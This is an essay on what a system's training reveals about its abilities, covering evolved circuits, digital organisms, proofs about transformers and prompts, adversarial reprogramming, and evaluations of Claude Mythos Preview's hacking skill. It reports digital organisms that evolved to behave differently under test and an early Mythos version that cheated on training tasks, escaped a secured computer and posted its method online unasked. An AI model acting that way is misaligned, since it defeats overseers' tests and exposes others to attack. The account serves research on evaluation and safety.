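The circuit returns to the same stable state every time the input goes high, so errors are very unlikely to build up over time. Engineers could establish this by studying the finished circuit, even without knowing how it measures time. Knowledge of the search could not provide the same assurance, because five-second tests could not show whether the circuit would go wrong after running for months.

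### An oscillator that was a radio

Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor and a resistor. Layzell provided ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them, and asked for 25 kHz without any capacitors. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so in early trials there was nothing for the search to improve. He therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. As Bird and Layzell give it, the score was

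score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the strength of the output, k is a constant, f is its average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings. The ratio rewards a steady frequency and the last bracket rewards being close to the target.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but on an oscilloscope their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The score covered only about two milliseconds of output, and the radio signals were steady enough for that long to be scored as oscillation.

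An oscillator needs no input, so an engineer listing the ways information could enter this one would have had little reason to include radio. Layzell had foreseen only one kind of interference, the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply. To stop a circuit from scoring by picking up that hum, he had the formula give no credit for frequency below 60 Hz.

Other circuits depended on their surroundings. One group of these worked only while the oscilloscope used to observe them was plugged in, because current flowed through it to ground. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading a stopped oscillator restored it, whether or not the iron was on, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order.

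### The same problem in software

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide in advance which parts of the environment can affect the circuit. If the program doesn't simulate radio waves, no circuit in it can receive them. This limit is real, but it depends on the program as written, which may differ from what the programmer intended.

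In 1997, for example, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected slow progress, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. As Lehman and colleagues recount, these solutions applied so much force that the simulator's value for it overflowed to zero. The simulator then recorded no strain on the aircraft or its pilot and gave a perfect score. Feldt's search reached this overflow because it raised the score, whereas the FORCEDENTRY attackers had to construct theirs deliberately.

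In another case, researchers used an evolutionary search to find many ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. They then disabled the gripper so that it could no longer open or close, expecting that the arm could only push the box clumsily. The search instead found ways for the arm to strike the box at just the right angle to force the gripper's fingers apart, after which the gripper held the box firmly.

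Charles Ofria's experiment is more troubling for anyone who relies on tests. He studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. He deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

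The test environment always supplied the same inputs, which differed from those in the main environment. A mutant that copied itself faster, but stopped copying when it received the test inputs, would pass the test and then outbreed the others. The deletions themselves favoured this combination, so no organism had to know that it was being tested. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but organisms now performed only some of the time the tasks that sped up their copying. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. He solved the problem by tracking each family of organisms in the main environment and deleting any member that copied itself faster there than its ancestors had.

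Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 that researchers sent in when asked for surprising results, so this is another selected sample. But they say that the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. In many of the cases, the researchers also found a fix once they saw what was happening.

### Choosing conditions that make a circuit dependable

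Circuits evolved on one chip still tend to depend on that chip. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, repeated this kind of experiment on a modern device. They first built a simple oscillator by hand, and its frequency varied by about 6% across four chips of the same model. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and tried it on three others. It produced no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third.

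In his 1996 paper, Thompson had proposed a remedy. He would test every candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and score it on how well it worked on all of them. A circuit that relied on a quirk of one chip would then score badly. *Explorations in design space* (Thompson, 1999) presented a strategy for evolving robustness, and Thompson and Layzell returned to the subject in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

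*On Evolvable Hardware*, a review by Gordon and Bentley, describes the result of one such experiment. Thompson listed conditions that affected the tone circuit, including temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture and position on the chip. He then continued evolving the original experiment's final population on five chips kept at the limits of these conditions. Some robustness evolved in four of five cases. The search could still use unconventional physics, but an effect that failed on some of the chips no longer scored highly.

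This is good evidence that changing the selection process can change what users may rely on, although the new process did not guarantee that a circuit would work under every combination of conditions within the limits. Varying the tests does not always help. Gordon and Bentley also report that Miller and Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, using only some of the 64 possible pairs as tests. The resulting circuits failed to multiply correctly in general, even when the researchers drew a new random set of pairs for every generation.

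Researchers can be more certain how an evolved circuit will behave if they restrict which circuits the search may consider. A Japanese laboratory evolved logic circuits in simulation and banned feedback, meaning any route by which a gate's output could return to its own input. Without feedback, the final output cannot depend on the exact delays of the gates, so once the signals have settled, a circuit gives the same answers in simulation and on any working chip of that type under standard conditions. In this case we can infer a limit on the circuits' behaviour from the search process, because the researchers excluded the circuits that could violate it. The ban would also have excluded Thompson's circuit, which is full of feedback. Bird and Layzell acknowledge this trade-off in general, saying that constraints make evolved circuits easier to understand but give up the possible advantages of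 unconventional ones.

In 1999 Thompson wrote that practical circuits of the unconventional kind were "in sight". Research on them nearly stopped soon afterwards, partly because the manufacturer discontinued the chip he had used. According to Whitley and colleagues, most people who evolve circuits now do so in simulation, because manufacturers need designs that work on every copy of a device.

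## Language models: what a different prompt makes them compute

Unlike Thompson's finished circuit, which did one job, a finished language model can do different things depending on its prompt, the text a user gives it. People can therefore keep finding new uses for the same weights after the model's release. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave arithmetic word problems to text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI already offered to the public. When they began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on a problem set called MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set.

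The phrase led the model to write out its working. Suppose a baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls, sells 45 and packs the rest in bags of 9. How many bags does he fill? A model that answers immediately has to produce the 3 without writing any steps. A model that writes out its working can first write 6 × 12 = 72, then 72 − 45 = 27, and then divide 27 by 9. Every token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can use each intermediate result in later steps. Kojima and colleagues then sent the question and the working back to the model and asked for the final number.

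They compared 16 openings on MultiArith, including these:

| Opening | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| None | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

Some of these gains come only from the format of the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model's score without working rose from 12.7% to 54.3% when the researchers changed the few words that asked for the final answer. The same change raised the MultiArith score only to 22.7%, so format explains little of the arithmetic result. Writing out the working did not help with common-sense questions and helped small models only a little.

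Other methods raised scores further than the phrase did. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, scored 12.5% on GSM8K when it answered at once and 43.0% with the phrase. It scored 56.9% with a few worked examples in the prompt, and 74.4% when the final answer was also chosen by a vote among many attempts. Its weights were the same throughout, so none of the three lower scores was the limit of what PaLM could do.

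People had some reason to expect the discovery. Other researchers had already raised scores by showing models worked examples, and two had tried a similar phrase on a simple problem in 2021. The web also contains many worked solutions, so a model that predicts web text well should be able to continue one. But Kojima and colleagues found no sign in the published details of the model's training that OpenAI had engineered it for multi-step reasoning, and a customer who just asked it questions would have seen it fail most of them. The scores are now out of date, because developers train current models to work through problems this way without being asked, using reinforcement learning on answers that software can check.

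### What a single pass cannot compute

The architecture partly explains these gains. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which send their input through a fixed number of layers (96 in the largest GPT-3 model). Each token is represented by a list of numbers. Every layer updates that list, first with information from other tokens, an operation called attention, and then with further arithmetic. The hardware can process all the tokens in a layer at the same time, which makes transformers fast to train. One run through all the layers, called a pass, produces the probabilities for one new token. A longer input adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers, so a pass has the same number of successive stages for ten tokens as for ten thousand.

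Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that this speed limits a single pass to solving problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a number of layers that stays fixed however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Each gate counts the 1s among its inputs and compares the total with a fixed number. For example, a gate might output 1 only if at most three of its inputs are 1.

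TC0 includes many tasks, such as multiplying two long numbers, but probably excludes many in which each step depends on the one before. One example is tracking a ball under one of five cups through a long list of swaps. A person following the ball needs one step per swap. Working on different parts of the list in parallel takes fewer steps, but no known method finishes in a fixed number of stages for lists of every length, and the standard conjecture is that none exists. If the conjecture is right, no transformer can do this task reliably in one pass, whatever its weights.

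The strong reading is most convincing here, because the proof covers every possible set of weights, and therefore every possible training process, using only facts about the architecture. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have limited precision, but *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far more precision than any real model uses.

The limit proved in the 2022 paper applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may solve short cases of a problem outside TC0. The limit also applies only to a single pass. If the model can use its own earlier output, the paper notes, "this would violate our formal setup". Chatbots use their own earlier output for every word after the first. Kojima and colleagues had published their results two months before the paper.

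### What written steps add

In a second paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains by writing tokens before it answers. The gain depends on how many tokens it may write for an input of n tokens:

| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can then compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
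| About log n (10 for an input of 1,000) | At most slightly more |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can, including the five cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the class P |

P is the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It covers most of what people use computers for.

They prove the last result by building a transformer that simulates a Turing machine and writes one token per step. Each token records what the machine just did, including the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. The transformer keeps no copy of the tape, so to read the current cell it has to calculate where the head is and look up the last token it wrote when the head was there.

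Attention makes the lookup awkward because it produces averages, not totals. If the head is at position 2 after 6 moves, averaging the moves gives 2/6. If it is at position 2 again after 12 moves, averaging gives 2/12. The transformer therefore computes 1/6 and 1/12 as well and applies layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed size. Both cases then give the same list:

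(2/6, 1/6, −2/6, −1/6) → (2, 1, −2, −1) / √10

(2/12, 1/12, −2/12, −1/12) → (2, 1, −2, −1) / √10

If we multiply two such lists entry by entry and add up the products, we get 1 when the positions match and less than 1 when they differ. For positions 2 and 4, the sum is about 0.98. Attention can use this difference to pick out the right token.

The construction needs small changes to the standard architecture, and it proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training would produce them. It also doesn't fully explain the gains on word problems. The baker's problem takes three steps, which the theory allows a 96-layer model to do in one pass. GPT-3 could probably have had weights that solved many of these problems in one pass, but training had not produced them. The theory does explain why writing out steps can help with much longer problems, which no set of weights could solve in one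 pass. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related result by Li and colleagues, who showed that written steps let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve problems that would otherwise need a layer for roughly every step.

The proof about a single pass was correct, but it limits only one component of a system that runs that component thousands of times. A NAND gate is also very limited until its output is connected to its input. The complete system still has a limit. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer that writes t tokens can do no more than a Turing machine can in roughly t² steps, if the input is no longer than t. For 100,000 tokens, that is about ten billion steps. Like finite memory, this limit leaves most questions about a model open.

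### Prompts as programs

These proofs allow different weights for each problem. Someone who uses a finished model can choose the prompt but not the weights, so it matters whether one fixed set of weights can run any program written in the prompt.

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows that an existing language model can carry out any computation a computer can if it is given an external memory. Schuurmans gave Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B a table in which to store named pieces of text. A short program fetched a prompt from the table, sent it to the model and stored the values in the reply. He restricted this program to simple operations such as text matching, so that it could not be doing the computing itself. The prompts described a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Every step of any computation on this machine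 is one of 29 cases, so he sent the model all 29 prompts and checked that every reply was right.

Not every model he tried succeeded. This one did not reliably follow instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else", so he had to rewrite the prompts to use only a plain "if".

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that prompting is Turing-complete without a separate memory. They describe a single transformer that can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. In their notation, this program adds one more 1 to a row of 1s on tape A:

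```
0  AR     move right on tape A
1  A?0    if the cell holds 1, go to line 0
2  A1     write 1
3  #      stop
```

The transformer writes down the machine's steps as it carries them out, and can reconstruct the state of the tapes from that record. It cannot have memorised all the functions, because there are infinitely many and it has finitely many weights. The prompt cannot list all the answers, because there are infinitely many inputs too. But Qiu and colleagues chose the weights by hand for this one purpose and assumed exact arithmetic. Their theorem does not show whether any model that a company has trained works like this.

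### Llama 4 and its 1,857 rules

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, answered that question for a model anyone can download, a version of Meta's Llama 4. They used a Lag system, a kind of computer that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. It consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step it looks at the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds the rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. Here is a toy example with three rules, "ab adds a", "bb adds ab" and "ba adds b":

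| String | First two symbols | Added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| a b b | a b | a |
| b b a | b b | a b |
| b a a b | b a | b |
| a a b b | | |

A Lag system's string serves as its memory. The string stays the same length when a rule adds one symbol and grows when a rule adds two. Lewandowski and colleagues translated the 15-state universal Turing machine into a Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules. Only 14 of those rules add two symbols, but without them the memory could never grow and the system would not be universal.

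The researchers wrote all 1,857 rules into a system prompt, a fixed text that comes before every input. At each step, the model received this prompt and the two symbols at the front of the string, and replied with one or two symbols and a marker to stop. A small outer program added the reply to the end of the string and moved along by one symbol. The researchers found a prompt that worked through an automated search, which tried a prompt, collected the rules that the model got wrong and revised the prompt. With the final prompt, Llama 4 applied every rule correctly. The researchers removed all randomness from its output, so the same pair of symbols always gets the same reply. The 1,857 correct replies are therefore enough to prove that the system can run any program.

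They had earlier done the same with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google then withdrew that model, so nobody outside the company can check the result now. The proof depends on a particular set of weights and a particular prompt, so a new version of a model would need a new check.

### Untrained networks and a trained codebook

The more surprising half of the paper is about untrained networks with random weights. These networks can't follow a prompt in English, so Lewandowski and colleagues searched for a codebook, which assigns each symbol of the Lag system a list of numbers to feed into the network. They trained two small networks to produce the codebook and translate the outputs back into symbols, but left the random network unchanged. They tried three quite different architectures, each with 30 sets of random weights. With 64 numbers per symbol, every run found a codebook that made the random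 network apply all 1,857 rules, sometimes after only about 1,000 rounds of training.

One paper concludes that a language model already has its computing power before training. According to the paper, training improves the model's "programmability", meaning how easily people can find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want.

The trained codebook weakens this conclusion because it may account for much of the result. It has 64 adjustable numbers for each of 249 symbols and the stop marker, or 16,000 in total. Picking one of 249 symbols takes about 8 bits, so the 1,857 rules take about 15,000 bits. The codebook could therefore hold the whole rule table even if each number stored only one bit. The researchers also trained the codebook on all 1,857 rules and tested it on the same ones, since the system has no others. We can't tell from this result whether the random network contributed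 something useful or training fitted the codebook to whatever the network happened to do.

The random network has to combine two symbols, because a rule depends on a pair and the codebook handles only one symbol at a time. But three unrelated architectures all succeeded, which suggests that almost any sufficiently complicated way of combining two lists of numbers would have worked. Most of the credit for the computation therefore seems to belong to the design of the codebook, just as we would normally credit a computer to whoever wired its transistors together.

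Someone who uses a chatbot can send it text but can't change the numbers that represent each token. Only people who can run the network themselves can use the codebook, and they could just as well train the network.

### Making an image classifier count squares

An older experiment separates more clearly what the network contributes from what the trained input contributes. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) took six image classifiers that other people had trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, such as "white shark" and "ostrich". They placed a small picture of one to ten squares in the middle of a large frame of coloured pixels. They assigned counts to labels in advance, so that "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. Then they adjusted only the frame's pixels until the classifier gave the right labels.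 With the trained frames, all six classifiers counted squares with at least 97.6% accuracy, although their weights never changed.

With other frames, the same classifiers recognised handwritten digits with 95% to 98% accuracy. They still did so when the researchers scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way, so that the digits no longer looked like anything in a photograph. On small colour pictures of animals and vehicles, their accuracy was 59% to 69%.

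The frame is the same for every picture, so it can't contain the answers. Elsayed and colleagues also show that it couldn't work on a purely linear network, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. If x is the picture, θ is the frame, and v and w are their weights, the output is

v·x + w·θ.

Changing the frame adds the same amount to the output for every picture and never alters how the network treats x. In a real classifier, the frame can change what the network does with the picture. The researchers also measured accuracy on digits they had not used to adjust the frame, a check the codebook experiment lacks. Their result is therefore good evidence that the classifiers contained flexible machinery that nobody had trained them to use this way.

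Elsayed and colleagues then tried the digits on untrained versions of the six networks. Five of them reached only 10% to 45%, where guessing gives 10%, and they concluded that the original training mattered. They were unsure why, and suggested that the random weights might simply be badly scaled. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, showed that this was close to the truth. The networks contain layers that rescale signals using averages recorded during training. In an untrained network these averages have default values, so the layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić ran 50 images of random noise through each network to record some averages, and blended each digit faintly into the whole frame instead of placing it in the middle. The results for the four architectures that appear in both papers were:

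| Network | Trained (2018) | Untrained (2018) | Untrained (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 45.4% | 90.2% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0% | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6% | 17.6% | 90.9% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3% | 10.3% | 72.0% |

For four years, the published evidence suggested that untrained networks mostly could not do this, but the main reason was a default setting. This supports Lewandowski and colleagues' view that networks have a good deal of flexibility before training. However, digits are an easy task, and the trained networks still did better.

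Englert and Lazić also prove that training can make a network less flexible. They consider simple two-layer networks trained for an unlimited time on data with two cleanly separated categories. For some new tasks, no frame can make such a network do much better than guessing, although suitable frames exist for networks with random weights. The proof covers a very special case, and they did not test it on realistic networks. But it shows that a training process could, at least in principle, set a bound on what an input can make a network do.

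Elsayed and colleagues compared their classifiers to weird machines, though here the attacker gains no access to the computer running the network. They also noted that some networks that process sequences can be Turing-complete. They predicted that an attacker who found inputs that made such a network perform a few simple operations, such as raising and lowering a counter, could combine them into any program. Schuurmans did something similar with a language model less than five years later.

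### Who supplies the ability

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that some prompt exists for every computable behaviour. They conclude that when a model fails at a task, we can in principle blame the prompt. On this view, none of the failures that many papers report, in planning or logical reasoning for example, shows a computational limit.

The argument assumes unlimited text. Every real model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, and Schuurmans pointed out in 2023 that this makes a model on its own a finite-state machine. In the Llama 4 experiment, the model receives only the rules and two symbols at a time, while the outer program holds the rest of the string. Ordinary chatbots have no such program, because they add to the end of a text but don't work through it from the beginning as the outer program does. The universal computer is therefore the model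 together with the outer program. This matters little in practice, because anyone who can call a model from a script can write the outer program in a few lines. Every other proof of Turing-completeness also assumes unlimited memory.

A more serious problem is that the model contributes very little to the computation. It only looks up a pair of symbols in a table that the prompt has given it. Lewandowski and colleagues compare language models with people who used to calculate by hand from a book of instructions. A clerk with the right book could work out the orbit of a comet without knowing any astronomy, and we would say that the astronomy was in the book. To make Llama 4 do anything useful this way, someone has to supply a complete program for the task, translated into the symbols of the Lag system. A laptop can run the same program many millions of times faster.

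The proof is therefore much less alarming than it sounds, but it complicates the idea of a capability. If a capability is anything that some input can make a system do, every language model with an outer program has every computable capability. A model trained without any Finnish could translate into Finnish if its prompt contained a translation program. The claim is true, but it is equally true of PowerPoint or a random network with a codebook, so we learn nothing about the model from it.

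We have to ask how much of the ability the user supplies. "Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic, yet it helped with hundreds of different problems, so the knowledge of how to solve them must have come from the weights. The prompt for Llama 4 contains the entire method. Many prompts fall in between, such as one that explains long multiplication to a model that can already recall the times tables. What we can learn about risk from such a prompt depends on whether the people we are worried about could have written it, and on whether they could have done the job just as well without the model.

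For the same reason, programmability covers most of what people mean when they ask what a model can do. There may be inputs that would make a random network compute everything Llama 4 can, and vice versa, but only Llama 4 can summarise a contract for someone who asks in plain English. It would be odd not to call that a difference in ability. Whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or uncovers existing ones is a separate question. Answering it takes experiments on trained models, not a proof of universality.

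The proofs rule out the safety claim that a model can't carry out some computation because its training never included it, since a user who knows the steps can put them in the prompt. A developer might still argue that a model lacks the knowledge to work out the steps for itself, but that is an empirical claim about the weights. The customers who tested text-davinci-002 by asking it for immediate answers show how easily someone can get it wrong. Programmability also changes from one version of a model to the next. In 2022, users needed a phrase that few people knew to get a model to reason step by step, but reasoning models now do this by default.

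## Claude Mythos Preview: hacking skill without training aimed at it

The prompt that turned Llama 4 into a universal computer contained the whole method. Anthropic's researchers gave far less instruction when they tested Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that the company announced on 7 April 2026. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model often found one and wrote a working exploit for it. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to develop an attack overnight and had a complete one in the morning. These engineers contributed almost nothing to the method, so the skill must have come mostly from the model's weights.

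Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe these tests in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* and write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy (the ability to work through a long task without help).

### What the statement covers

In the post, "these capabilities" refers to finding unknown flaws and building exploits for them with little or no human guidance. The word "explicitly" limits the claim to what Anthropic was aiming at, so the model could still have learned about hacking from its training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists that data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. The public web contains decades of bug reports, security fixes and explanations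 of old attacks, so a model that learns to predict it will learn a good deal about security. The statement also leaves open whether later stages of training included some security exercises, and whether anyone at Anthropic expected the result.

Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. This is plausible because both tasks start with working out how the code behaves on inputs its author never considered. An exploit then usually takes several steps that have to fit together, so it helps to be able to plan, run the program, see what went wrong and try again. If so, rewarding good programming also unintentionally rewards much of what an attacker needs.

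Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the same explanation and cites the model's record scores on coding tests. Those scores fit the explanation but don't prove it, because a model could improve at coding and hacking for separate reasons. A direct test would require a second large model that differed only in how much security material it was trained on, which would be very expensive.

### How Anthropic noticed

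Early signs during training suggested that the model would have strong general abilities. Anthropic was worried enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking an early version's behaviour before letting staff use the model widely. Staff began using it on 24 February. The early signs concerned general ability, and Anthropic learned how good the model was at hacking by testing it.

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, its best earlier model. In March the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and in internal tests the model almost never succeeded at building exploits without help. Staff were already using Mythos Preview by then, so anyone who relied on Anthropic's public description was reading about the previous model.

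One comparison used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser and that Mozilla fixed in version 148. The researchers gave each model crashes from the old version and asked for an exploit. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more. The test was easier than attacking a real browser because it left out Firefox's sandbox and some other defences. Nearly every success used the same two flaws, but when the researchers removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. In all, it could exploit four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably.

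Another internal test covers about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It ranks the worst crash a model can cause on a five-step scale, where the top step is complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third step once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached the top step on ten fully patched targets.

The older tests were no longer much use for measuring Mythos Preview's hacking ability. It solved all 35 exercises that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, in every one of ten attempts, and a perfect score shows only a minimum level of ability. On tests based on known flaws, the model may also have read the solution during training. Anthropic's researchers therefore asked it to search for flaws that nobody had reported. By their account, it found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old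 bug in the operating system OpenBSD. Security contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

More than 99% of these flaws were still unpatched in April, so Anthropic couldn't responsibly publish the details. It acknowledged that this made some of its claims hard to verify. For some flaws, it published cryptographic fingerprints of its documents so readers can later confirm that it already had those documents.

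### Project Glasswing

Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave access, for security work only, to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair their software before others had models this capable.

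Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that their main concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine these into a complete one, not its skill at finding flaws. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out in advance how the company assesses dangerous models and what safeguards they need. According to the system card, this policy did not require Anthropic to restrict the model's release. Anthropic did so because of what the tests found.

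The restriction could only delay wider access to this level of hacking skill. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models of this level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. In July, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The leading open model was then about as good as Opus 4.6 on short tasks, and AISI did not predict when an open model would match Mythos Preview.

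Anthropic has since widened access in stages. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that the model's successor was available in the company's security product. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who qualify.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of exercises that AISI designed. In one kind, called a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts these challenges into levels, and the hardest typically require ten years' experience or more. Before April 2025, no model could complete any challenge at that level. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

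Each challenge tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real intrusion may involve dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never took over the whole network.

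The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones. Nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own, but could not say whether well-defended networks were safe from it.

Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. It got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the result was little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. A few weeks later AISI received a newer checkpoint, a version of the weights from later in the model's development. That checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. The earlier failure therefore did not establish an upper limit on capability, even for a model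 with the same name.

### Doubling times

AISI also measures how the length of the tasks that models can complete has grown over time. It estimates how long each of its shorter cyber tasks would take a human expert, using timed attempts for over a third of them and experts' guesses for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes with a given reliability, here 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every d months, then

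horizon after t months = horizon now × 2^(t/d).

In November 2025 AISI estimated d, the time it takes the horizon to double, at 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the earlier rate and about 94 minutes at the revised one.

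Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also appeared in April, were well above both trends. AISI couldn't say by how much, because its suite has only six tasks longer than eight hours and none longer than twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them. They did so even though AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task. That limit keeps results comparable over the years but understates what recent models can do. In May, AISI was unsure whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

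The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months is fairly stable. Leaving out any one of the earlier models gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculates a similar 4.2 months from the software tasks of the research organisation METR. But the growth rate is fitted to only a handful of models, and AISI warns that it is not a forecast.

Later results make an isolated jump less likely. Over the summer and autumn, AISI built harder simulations, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no route planted for the attacker to find. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 times, with an infrastructure fault stopping its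 twelfth run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, although a set-up error gave the model a head start and no security team was watching.

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so they measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. It has not yet tested Claude models on Zero Energy, so a direct comparison with Mythos Preview isn't possible. AISI, which has followed these skills since 2023, had expected the simulation to hold out "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

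### How much the training had told its designers

Some of this history suggests that Anthropic could infer very little about what the model could do from knowing how it was trained. The company knew every step of the training but still needed tests to discover how well the model could hack, and most of its existing tests were too easy to measure this. Anthropic also admits that it didn't know how much risk the early versions posed when staff began using them. It had seen the model cheat on some tasks during training, but couldn't tell how this would carry over to real work. In one later test, an early version was told to escape from a secured computer. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

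But Anthropic had allowed for better models. It had a team testing for exploits and a five-step scale whose top two steps neither Opus 4.6 nor Sonnet 4.6 had reached. Outsiders could see the direction too. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that models had shown sophisticated cyber skills throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 was already a notable jump. Anyone who knew that coding and autonomy were improving, and that exploits depend on both, had good reason to expect better exploits from the next model.

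It was much harder to predict how much better, partly because the size of the jump depends on what we measure:

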